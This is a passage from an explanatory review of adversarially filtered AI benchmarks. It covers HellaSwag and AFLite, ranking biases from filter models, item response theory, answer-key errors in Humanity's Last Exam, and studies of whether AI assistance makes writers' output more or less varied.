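| Best model at publication | Below 60% | 47.3% |
| Best model in an April 2020 study | 91.0% | 85.6% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). SWAG stayed hard for a few months and HellaSwag for less than a year. Zellers and colleagues had estimated that a model would need a billion hours on a single graphics chip to match people on HellaSwag, unless algorithms improved. Eleven months later, models had closed most of the gap with human performance.

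Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models, although the test has serious faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from each item or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending out of four about 92% of the time with the context and 70% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also had a model annotate the items. In 85.1% of them, it found wildly implausible wrong endings, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

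BERT could not reliably recognise HellaSwag's machine-written endings in 2019, but newer models can, so HellaSwag now has the same fault as SWAG. Filtering removes only the clues that the model used as the filter can detect, and later models can use the clues that remain.

### AFLite

SWAG's method needs a large supply of machine-written wrong answers, and it retrains the filter in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version, AFLite, which works on existing items and trains a large model only once. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it in detail and test it on other datasets, including SNLI:

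1. RoBERTa trains on a small sample of the data, a tenth in the case of SNLI. The researchers then set this sample aside.
2. RoBERTa turns each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. The software splits these items at random many times. Each time, a simple classifier learns to predict the label from the numbers in one part and is tried on the other part.
4. Each item receives a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it.
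5. The software removes the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a threshold, and goes back to step 3.

Suppose 50 classifiers that were not trained on an item predict its label, and 45 are right. The item's score is 45/50 = 0.9, so it would be a candidate for removal if the threshold were 0.75.

The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering. The middle column controls for the smaller amount of training data.

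| | Full SNLI | Random subset of the same size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, given only the hypothesis | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa went from scoring 4.5 points above people to scoring 15 points below them. Repeating the loop contributed to this fall. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. The large fall in the hypothesis-only score suggests that AFLite removed many artefacts. But people also lost 10 points, so a larger share of the remaining items are confusing, disputed or mislabelled.

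Training on a filtered set can also help. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either the full SNLI or a less strictly filtered version a third of its size, and then on Adversarial NLI. On round 1 of Adversarial NLI, it scored 65.1% with the filtered version and 58.5% with the full one, but on round 2 the filtered version improved its score by less than a point. This is some evidence that RoBERTa had been learning shortcuts from the discarded items. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may also throw out items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

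### Unfair comparisons between models

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 items correctly, and 8 of the 20 items that A misses are also among B's misses. A third model, A2, is a newer version of A. It also scores 80, but it shares 16 of A's 20 mistakes. A researcher now builds a harder test from the 20 items that A got wrong:

| Model | All 100 items | The 20 items A missed |
|---|---|---|
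| A | 80% | 0% |
| A2 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 60% |

The three models are equally good on the full set, but B appears far better on the new test. If the researcher had used B's mistakes instead, B would have scored zero and A 60%. Some of A's mistakes will come from chance in a single training run, but A2 loses marks because it shares A's more lasting weaknesses.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 models and four datasets. They built an AFLite filter from each model in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining items. Each filter's classifiers learned only from training data, so the test items could not influence the filter.

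Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest filter, where guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter. Some of this is noise, because scores on MultiNLI and SNLI fell to between 35% and 45%, and a few items can change a model's rank when scores are that close. But when the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose.

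The stronger filters also kept more items that the original annotators had disagreed on. The first pass mostly removed items with near-unanimous labels. The ranking on a filtered test may therefore depend heavily on the items with the most doubtful answers.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in datasets that people wrote while trying to fool a live model. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model that writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. This evidence is weaker because writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models.

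Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method in a later version with the same title. This method, TextFooler, rewords existing items to make a model fail. All three methods could make tests harder, and a stronger adversary lowered scores further. With all three, how models ranked could still depend heavily on which model served as the adversary.

HellaSwag seems to be an exception, because BERT-Large served as the filter and still had the highest score of any model at publication. But it already had a large lead over older models, scoring about 27 points higher on SWAG than the best model available when that test came out. The human check also undid some of the filtering. On the video captions, BERT was right 25.5% of the time before people replaced the wrong endings that seemed realistic, and 51.7% of the time on the finished test.

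### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing items by model failure is the wrong approach even if it works as intended. They count writing against a live model as a form of the same thing. In their view, a good benchmark meets four criteria:

- **Validity.** If one model clearly outscores another, it should be better at the task itself. The items must cover the full range of language and skills involved and contain few artefacts.
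- **Reliable labels.** Answers should be correct and unambiguous, or the scoring should allow for reasonable disagreement. People can disagree, for example, about whether eating a burrito entails eating a sandwich.
- **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough and hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- **Social bias.** The test should reveal harmful biases in models and should not reward them.

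Filtering can make a test less valid by removing questions on skills that are easy for current models but still a necessary part of what the test measures. Suppose 30% of the questions in a reading test are about dates, and the filter model answers all of them correctly. The filtered test contains no date questions, so a later model that cannot handle dates loses no points.

Bowman and Dahl also object that such tests favor models simply for differing from the filter model. In the invented example, B beats A by 60 points without being any better. A developer could deliberately raise a new model's score this way by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

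Filtering does worst on label reliability, given what Phang and colleagues found about disputed items, and it does not by itself address social bias. The strongest argument for filtering is statistical power. According to Bowman and Dahl, detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that half a million inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Making the test harder is much cheaper, but the gain in statistical power disappears if the filter pushes every model's score close to chance.

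### Replies to the objection

One reply is to filter with several models, so that no single model's mistakes determine the test. Phang and colleagues suggest this, but warn that it would cost more and would still select disputed items.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that using a panel of models reduces the penalty for its members without removing it. Suppose four models answer each item, and the researchers keep an item if fewer than half of the models get it right. Model A's answer affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the researchers remove the item if A is right, because two of the four have succeeded, and keep it if A is wrong. A's answer can therefore cause them to remove items that A gets right and keep items that A gets wrong, but never the reverse.

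The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. In simulations with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a member's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, the drop was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64.

Adding models from the same family helps less. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other members of that family lost an average of 0.66 points, even though they were not on the panel. Li also studied MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers removed questions that more than half of an eight-model panel answered correctly. Four of those models belonged to the Llama 2 family. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant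 of Llama 2. People also reviewed the questions after the filtering, so the panel may not be the only cause.

Another reply is to keep ordinary items alongside the adversarial ones, as Kiela and colleagues recommend for Dynabench. The ordinary items cover skills that a filter would remove from the test, and reporting the two scores separately shows whether a model has improved in general or only on the filter's weak points. Bowman and Dahl accept a similar arrangement, in which a conventional benchmark would be used for regular testing and occasional competitions would measure how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each of several models. Because the competitions search for each model's failures separately, no model is penalised for being the only one targeted.

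Zellers and colleagues propose replacing HellaSwag once models solve it, and doing the same with each later version. Each replacement would keep the format but use the best generator and filter then available. This keeps the test hard, but each version still depends on a particular filter model. It also requires a generator that makes mistakes people can see. As generators improve, more of their "wrong" endings will make sense, and people will have to reject more of them.

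None of these remedies guarantees that a test covers the whole task. Someone still has to decide what the task includes and check the items against it.

### Difficult items and useful items

A low score can come from hard questions, ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compares "What is a capital of Georgia?" with "Who founded Tbilisi?" The first is ambiguous, since Georgia is both a US state and a country, while the second is clear but hard. The same share of people or models might get each one right, but better-informed people should do better on the second. Knowing more may not help anyone guess which Georgia the first one means.

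Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses this information. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together, from a record of who answered what correctly. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use a version with three properties per item:

P(correct) = *γ* + (1 − *γ*) / (1 + e^−*α*(*θ* − *β*))

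Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the item's difficulty. The guessing parameter *γ* is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. The discrimination parameter *α* is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

For example, two four-option items might both have a difficulty of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.2. A weak model has an ability of 0 and a strong one has an ability of 2.

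| | Weak model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item with discrimination 2 | 34% | 91% | 62.5% |
| Item with discrimination 0.2 | 59% | 66% | 62.5% |

The first item separates the two models by 57 points and the second by only 7, so the second is nearly useless for comparing them, even though the items look equally hard by average score. A filter based only on one model's failures cannot detect this difference.

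Vania and colleagues applied the method to 29 datasets, using 18 models at five stages of training. To find which datasets could still measure progress, they calculated how steeply each item's curve rises at the best model's ability level. The top three datasets were HellaSwag; Quoref, which tests whether a model can follow references through a passage; and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. SNLI and MultiNLI were largely saturated. So HellaSwag was still useful for comparing strong models in 2021, even though RoBERTa scored 84.1% on it.

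Of the five datasets with the hardest items, which included NewsQA and the second version of SQuAD, only MC-TACO was also among the three best at separating strong models. The gap between human and RoBERTa scores also had a correlation of only 0.21 with the steepness measure. A test on which people far outscore models may therefore still be bad at telling strong models apart.

Item response theory cannot show what an item measures. If stronger models are better at spotting machine-written endings, HellaSwag will separate them from weaker models even if they have no more common sense. Chizhov and colleagues tested models without the context, which exposes this fault even when an item has a good discrimination score.

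Sung and colleagues include people in the estimates and combine the results into one score per question. The score rises with the gap between skilled people and skilled models and with how well the question separates test-takers, and it falls when human experts disagree. By this measure, Bamboogle and FM2, two datasets designed to be hard for models, had been easier for models than for people since 2022. The researchers' own dataset, AdvQA, scored highest, but they had rewarded its writers according to the same measure.

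Researchers can also select items by how well they separate models rather than by how often models fail them. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) did this for an early inference test by removing items whose curves were too flat, meaning that the chance of a correct answer rose too little with ability. *Benchmark^2* (2026) describes a test that keeps about 35% of the original items, choosing those that separate models well and on which weaker models seldom beat stronger ones. The shorter test ranked models in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and its stability score rose from 0.59 to 0.69. This method can keep easy items if they separate weak models from average ones, but it still removes items that every current model gets right, including any that a future model might fail.

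## Expert exams screened against the strongest models

Nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The exam has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, organised the project and released the exam in January 2025.

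### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organisations and the question writers, describes how a question got into the test:

1. A specialist entered a question with its answer and a detailed solution.
2. Leading models tried to answer it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image.
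3. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right.
4. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored the question and suggested improvements.
5. The organisers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to beat the models | More than 70,000 |
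| Questions that beat them and went to reviewers | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after review | 6,000 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 |

Fewer than one in five attempts beat the models, and fewer than one in five of the questions that did ended up in the public test. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers were training their models on the public ones.

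The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. If six models each guess independently among five options, the chance that all six are wrong is only 26%, while the chance that at most one is right is 66%. Without this allowance, the screen would throw out most of the multiple-choice questions that no model can solve.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards are much larger than the bonuses for crowdworkers, but in both cases a question earns nothing if a model can answer it.

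### How long the questions stayed hard

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1 scored 8.0% on the full set of 2,500 questions, the highest score of any model used to screen submissions. The other three models that had screened every question scored between 2.7% and 4.6%. These scores were bound to be low because the organisers had removed nearly every question those models could answer. They were above zero partly because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time, as the retrained models did with AdversarialQA. On the questions without images, o3-mini, which was not used for screening, scored 13.4%.

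Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025. Phan and colleagues had forecast that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 40.4% on the questions without images, by Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

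The test went from nearly unsolved to about three-quarters solved in 22 months. Anthropic's model had tools, which probably accounts for part of the rise. The organisers had tried to keep out questions that a web search could answer. They compared models with and without search, and people then inspected each question that only the model with search got right. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, questions from a backup pool replaced some of those removed.

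### Easy questions with the same aim

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) also looks for questions that leading models get wrong, but it looks for them among easy questions. It has 544 prompts, in groups of four similar prompts. Each group is based on a prompt chosen because it was simple, easy to relate to and surprising for a model to fail. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

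The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and similar prompts. A single failure, like those that let questions into HLE, is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that still defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Organisers can easily check entries such as counting coffee mugs, but very few people can say how many tendons are attached to a bone in a hummingbird's tail, so a mistake by the person who wrote that question could go unnoticed.

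### Why screening collects wrong answers

Screening software compares a model's answer with the answer key, the list of answers that the test's makers treat as correct. If the key is wrong, the software marks a correct answer as a failure and lets the question through. A model can pass such a question only by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose that specialists submit 10,000 questions and 5% of them, or 500, have a wrong answer key. Models "fail" 95% of these, so 475 get through. Models fail 10% of the 9,500 questions with correct keys, so 950 of those get through. In total, 1,425 questions pass the screen, and a third of them have wrong keys.

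Now suppose that the models improve and fail only 2% of the sound questions. Only 190 sound questions get through, but there are still 475 flawed ones, which make up 71% of the total. In general:

flawed share = *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*s*)

Here *w* is the share of submissions with a wrong answer key, *f* is how often models fail those questions, and *s* is how often they fail sound ones. As models get better, *s* falls towards zero and the share of flawed questions among those that pass the screen rises towards 100%, even if the writers are as careful as before.

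| | Models fail 10% of sound questions | Models fail 2% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions that get through | 475 | 475 |
| Sound questions that get through | 950 | 190 |
| Flawed share | 33% | 71% |
| Flawed share if reviewers then catch half of the wrong keys | 20% | 56% |
| Wrong keys that reviewers must catch to get the share down to 5% | 89% | 98% |

The last two rows assume that reviewers never reject a sound question. Even so, if reviewers catch half of all mistakes, a perfect model would score about 80% on the resulting test in the first case and below 50% in the second.

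HLE's numbers are closer to the first case. If 5% of its 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and models failed 95% of those, about 3,300 (26%) of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers would have been flawed. The 5% is invented, but it is not a high rate for difficult questions on narrow subjects.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A writer who has made a mistake sees every leading model disagree with their answer, as they would if the question were too hard for the models. The same problem arose in Adversarial NLI, where other people confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. But those items were about short passages, so any careful reader could check them.

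### Audits of the answer key

HLE's reviewers judged whether questions followed the guidelines, but did not have to verify the solutions in full. The organisers therefore ran two audits before the release, each on 200 questions, in which students from leading US universities worked through the problems. The organisers, auditors and original writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, such as answers that depended on rounding. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the published answers, though with a sample of 200, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

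FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, got a higher figure for biology and chemistry. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research, and found about 29% wrong or misleading. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

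The makers responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases another reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was right. They also say that some questions come from the writers' own unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

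The argument about single reviewers is good, and the gap between 18% and 25% supports it, though even 18% is nearly one question in five. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker, because if only the writer has seen the evidence, nobody else can tell a hard question from a mistaken one. The makers themselves promised answers that are "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

### A check of every question

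Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the key. A panel of Alibaba's experts made the final decision.

The experts found 668 questions sound as published. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the experts chose between them or combined them. This repaired another 1,143 questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

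More than 668 answers were right, because many of the 1,143 needed changes only to the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The researchers also classed some questions as uncertain because they were cautious about whole subjects, including the humanities, in which they could not easily establish one correct answer.

The changes in models' scores allow a better estimate. The table covers questions without images. "Affected" questions are those whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues corrected.

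| Model | All questions: original | Corrected | Affected questions: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the affected questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the affected ones make up about 10/38 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation gives the same figure for the other three models in the table. The 26% is an upper estimate of the share of wrong answers, since some corrections only fixed a formula or an unclear phrase.

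All seven models with published results scored higher on the corrected versions of the affected questions than on the corrected test as a whole. The difference was large for Grok (43.1% against 29.0%) and tiny for Gemini. One would expect this if many of these questions had got into the test because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were difficult. But the researchers had seen the models' answers while making the corrections, so some of the new answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give.

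One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, a way of making a language model faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next word, and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The probability of accepting a word is:

min(1, target model's probability for the word / draft model's probability for the word)

The question was what share of words gets accepted if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The published answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use slightly different calculations on a graphics chip and so round numbers differently. These rounding differences can happen in practice, but they are not part of the method, so any model that applied the theory correctly would have been marked wrong.

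Zhai and colleagues repaired answer keys in five subjects, and wrong answers were the most common fault in all five. In biology and medicine, wrong answers made up 97% of the faults in answers, and vague or incomplete answers were rare.

### Bug reports and HLE-Diamond

After the release, HLE's organisers paid people to report errors. They checked each report and consulted the question's writer when necessary. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. Researchers could switch to it once models approached the highest score possible given the errors in the original. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and a model matches none of them, that limit is 84.6%, about 10 points above Claude Fable 5.2's score.

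The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes HLE-Diamond among the tests in the firm's main index and lists the original HLE under "legacy" evaluations.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the refined test in October 2026, according to the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Its remaining mistakes should be more informative about its abilities than mistakes on the original test were, provided that the smaller set really has fewer wrong answer keys.

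### Checks that find wrong answers

The most reliable check is to have a second specialist solve the question without seeing the key. Someone who reads a finished solution can easily follow it into the same error, but two people working separately will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose the second specialists solve 80% of the sound questions and match a wrong key only 5% of the time, and the organisers keep only questions where the two answers agree. In the first case above, 760 sound questions and 24 flawed ones remain, so the share of flawed questions falls from 33% to 3%. In the second case, it falls from 71% to 14%.

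If a question takes one specialist hours to solve, this check will take another specialist hours too, and few people may be qualified to do it. The check also removes a fifth of the test's sound questions in this example, probably including some of the hardest. HLE's organisers used full solutions only for their samples.

Fewer questions are wasted if they are discarded only after discussion. If the second specialist disagrees with the answer key, the writer can defend it and a third person can decide. In the makers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, a single reviewer's objections would have ruled out 25% of the questions, while the fuller process ruled out 18%, which suggests how much discussion matters. But the writer has a prize and authorship of the paper at stake, so someone else should make the final decision.

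Models can also help check the answer key. The models used for screening can't show which keys are wrong, because they disagreed with the key on nearly every question that passed. A newer model is more useful, especially if it repeatedly gives the same answer and that answer differs from the key. A model's confidence helps too. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each answer and measured how far this confidence was from their actual accuracy, on a scale where 0 is perfect. After the researchers corrected the affected questions, GPT-5.2's error on them fell from 63 to 28, because much of its apparent overconfidence had come from right answers being marked wrong. An organiser with little money for checking could therefore start with the questions on which a strong model confidently contradicts the key.

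By late 2026, models could correct specialists at the frontier of a subject. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers had counted as wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

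A fair audit needs to recheck a random sample of the questions that the model appears to have answered correctly, as well as those it appears to have got wrong. Rechecking only the apparent errors can raise the model's score but never lower it, and it misses questions where the model and the writer made the same mistake, because their answers agree.

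## Are the writers more creative, or only faster?

Screening tests whether the strongest models can answer a question, not whether working with or against a model has made the writer more inventive. Someone who produces twice as many hard questions in an hour may be having better ideas, or may just be typing less and accepting more suggestions.

### What counts as creative

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) uses the psychologist Teresa Amabile's definition of creativity, in which a response to an open-ended task is creative if it is both novel and appropriate. For a test item, "appropriate" means careful readers agree on one right answer and need the intended skill to find it. "How many of the soldiers were left-handed?" is an unusual question about a battle, but it is useless in a reading test if the passage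 doesn't include that information.

Whether a question is new depends on what you compare it with. Suppose 100 people who usually ask "who" and "when" questions each get a suggestion to compare two quantities, and they all follow it. Each person has written something new for them, but all 100 questions are now comparisons. So a suggestion can make each writer more original while making the group's questions less varied.

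Wan and Kalman describe variety in a collection by how many kinds of thing it contains, how evenly those kinds are represented and how much they differ from each other. A count of distinct words, like the one in Wallace's 20-round experiment, measures only the first.

Most recent experiments on AI-assisted writing measure how alike the texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives a score of 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and less the more they differ. With *n* texts, each text gets an average:

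average similarity of a text = sum of its similarities to the other texts / (*n* − 1)

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between texts A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. The average similarity to the other two texts is 0.7 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C, so C is the most original. The average for the whole group is 0.6, and a lower figure would mean more variety. These scores don't measure quality, so researchers also need people to rate the texts.

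### What studies of item writing measured

*Models in the Loop* presents the generative assistant as a way to speed up writing while leaving room for human creativity. It compares the settings by speed, error rate and value as training data, and a writer could do well on all three by accepting good suggestions.

Later summaries describe the benefits in similar terms. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) credits generative assistants with faster collection and WANLI with better training data. Both benefits are real, but neither shows that anyone had more original ideas. Wallace's comparison of word variety is more relevant to creativity, though the longer sentences in the adversarial groups could explain much of the difference.

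Nangia and colleagues had graders rate the creativity of each question directly, but no model helped the writers in their trial. The best evidence on how a model's help affects originality comes from studies of people writing stories, essays and advertisements.

### When everyone gets similar suggestions

In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some people wrote short stories on their own and others could first see plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative. But Wan and Kalman report that the assisted stories were also more alike, with similarity 10.7% higher among writers who could see one idea and 8.9% higher among those who could see five.

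All the plot ideas had come from the same kind of request to the same model. Wan and Kalman suspected this was the problem, since an idea can be new to each writer even when all the others received it too. They invented ten "personas" with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each persona.

On a scale where 100 means identical, plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, and plots by the same persona 87.4. Thirty plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt scored 91.0. The personas may not be the only reason the persona plots were less alike. Each persona's plots came from a single request for 31 ideas, so the model could avoid repeating itself, while the original prompt was run 30 separate times on a different model.

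People then wrote stories with or without the personas' plots. The assisted stories were as varied as the unassisted ones, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when each writer saw only one plot. The loss of variety in the earlier experiment therefore probably came at least partly from how the researchers had obtained the suggestions.

WANLI's many different prompts should have had much the same effect on its drafts as the personas had on the plots.

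A second assistant may also help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. For a creative essay, for example, one assistant focused on imagination and the other on structure. A model extracted the main ideas from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these were between writers.

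Average similarity was 0.735 without an assistant, 0.748 with one and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant but small, and the difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance. Essays scored 0.33 points higher with one assistant and 0.23 points higher with two, on a five-point scale, according to a model whose scores agreed fairly well with human ratings. More of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused, and they had only about five minutes per essay.

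### Paying for originality

A writer who earns a fixed fee has little reason to avoid writing what everyone else writes. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether financial incentives would change this. They had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write product pitches for a digital camera.

Half of the writers in each study had a GPT-5 mini assistant, which they had to use at least once. The researchers also divided the writers into those who competed for bonuses that went only to the most original texts and those who earned a bonus if their text met a standard of technical quality.

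Assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. The comparisons covered two studies, two kinds of bonus and seven embedding models. They are not independent, because they reuse the same texts.

Most of the similarity came from the model's drafts. The first full drafts were on average 43% more alike than the submitted texts, so people's later changes and requests restored much of the variety. In the story study, the wording of the final texts was about as varied with the assistant as without it, but the stories were still more alike when measured with embedding models, because writers had changed the phrasing more thoroughly than the story itself.

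Among writers with the assistant, the originality bonus made product pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. Stories were also more varied on most measures, but those differences could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, assisted texts were less varied than texts by people working alone, and their technical quality was somewhat lower.

The assistant did not save much time either. Story writers who had it spent 18.6 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for those who didn't. Writers with the assistant still had to read, judge and revise what it produced.

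Jo and Raghavan also saved each writer's text every five seconds, along with the whole conversation with the assistant. This allowed them to estimate how much of a finished text came from the model:

adoption = runs of words that the model wrote first / all runs of words in the finished text

A run of words that first appeared in the writer's own request counts as the writer's. The researchers used runs of ten words for stories and three for pitches. Median adoption for the pitches was 0.67 with the originality bonus and 0.87 with the quality bonus. Story writers who used the assistant but adopted little of its text produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. This doesn't prove that adopting less text causes more variety, because people with stronger ideas of their own may adopt less.

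Applying the same formula to a generative assistant's logs would show how much of each question the writer had typed, but not reliably who had supplied the idea. A ten-word question contains eight runs of three words, and changing the fifth word affects three of them. Adoption would be 5/8, or 0.63, even if that one word made an easy question hard.

### Where people contribute

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested which stage of writing benefits most from a person. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage, working from the previous stage's output. 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories, and 227 others rated them.

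Stories produced entirely by people scored 4.35 out of 7 for creativity and 0.53 for variety (1 minus the average similarity). Stories produced entirely by the model scored higher for creativity, at 5.10, but much lower for variety, at 0.19. Li and colleagues then gave people one role in the process and left the rest to the model.

| People's role | Human contributions per story | Model stages after the last one | Variety of the final stories |
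|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 5 | 0.358 |
| Drafting | 1 | 4 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 1 | 0.214 |
| Revising | 2 | 0 | 0.401 |

Reviewing added little variety, not significantly more than the model produced alone. The reviewers could only comment on a story, and the model seldom made much use of their comments. Revising and planning added the most variety. The revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, 4.54, but no difference in creativity between the groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

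Planning may be the better use of a person's time. The revisers contributed to each story twice and the planners only once, but the variety of their stories did not differ significantly. Stories that people had planned and stories that people had drafted were about equally varied at first, but the later model stages removed more of the variety from the drafted ones.

Li and colleagues had another model classify the changes in the all-human and all-model stories. People often removed parts of a story or changed the role those parts played. The model writing the stories mostly reworded existing text or added detail. Rewording can raise an embedding-based score without changing the plot, so even the model's small gain in variety over successive revisions may be superficial.

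In CulturalBench, writers have something like the planner's role, since they supply an idea that the model turns into a question. WANLI's workers were in principle revisers, but they left almost all of the text unchanged, so their work was closer to reviewing. But they decided the labels, which the reviewers in the story experiment could not do.

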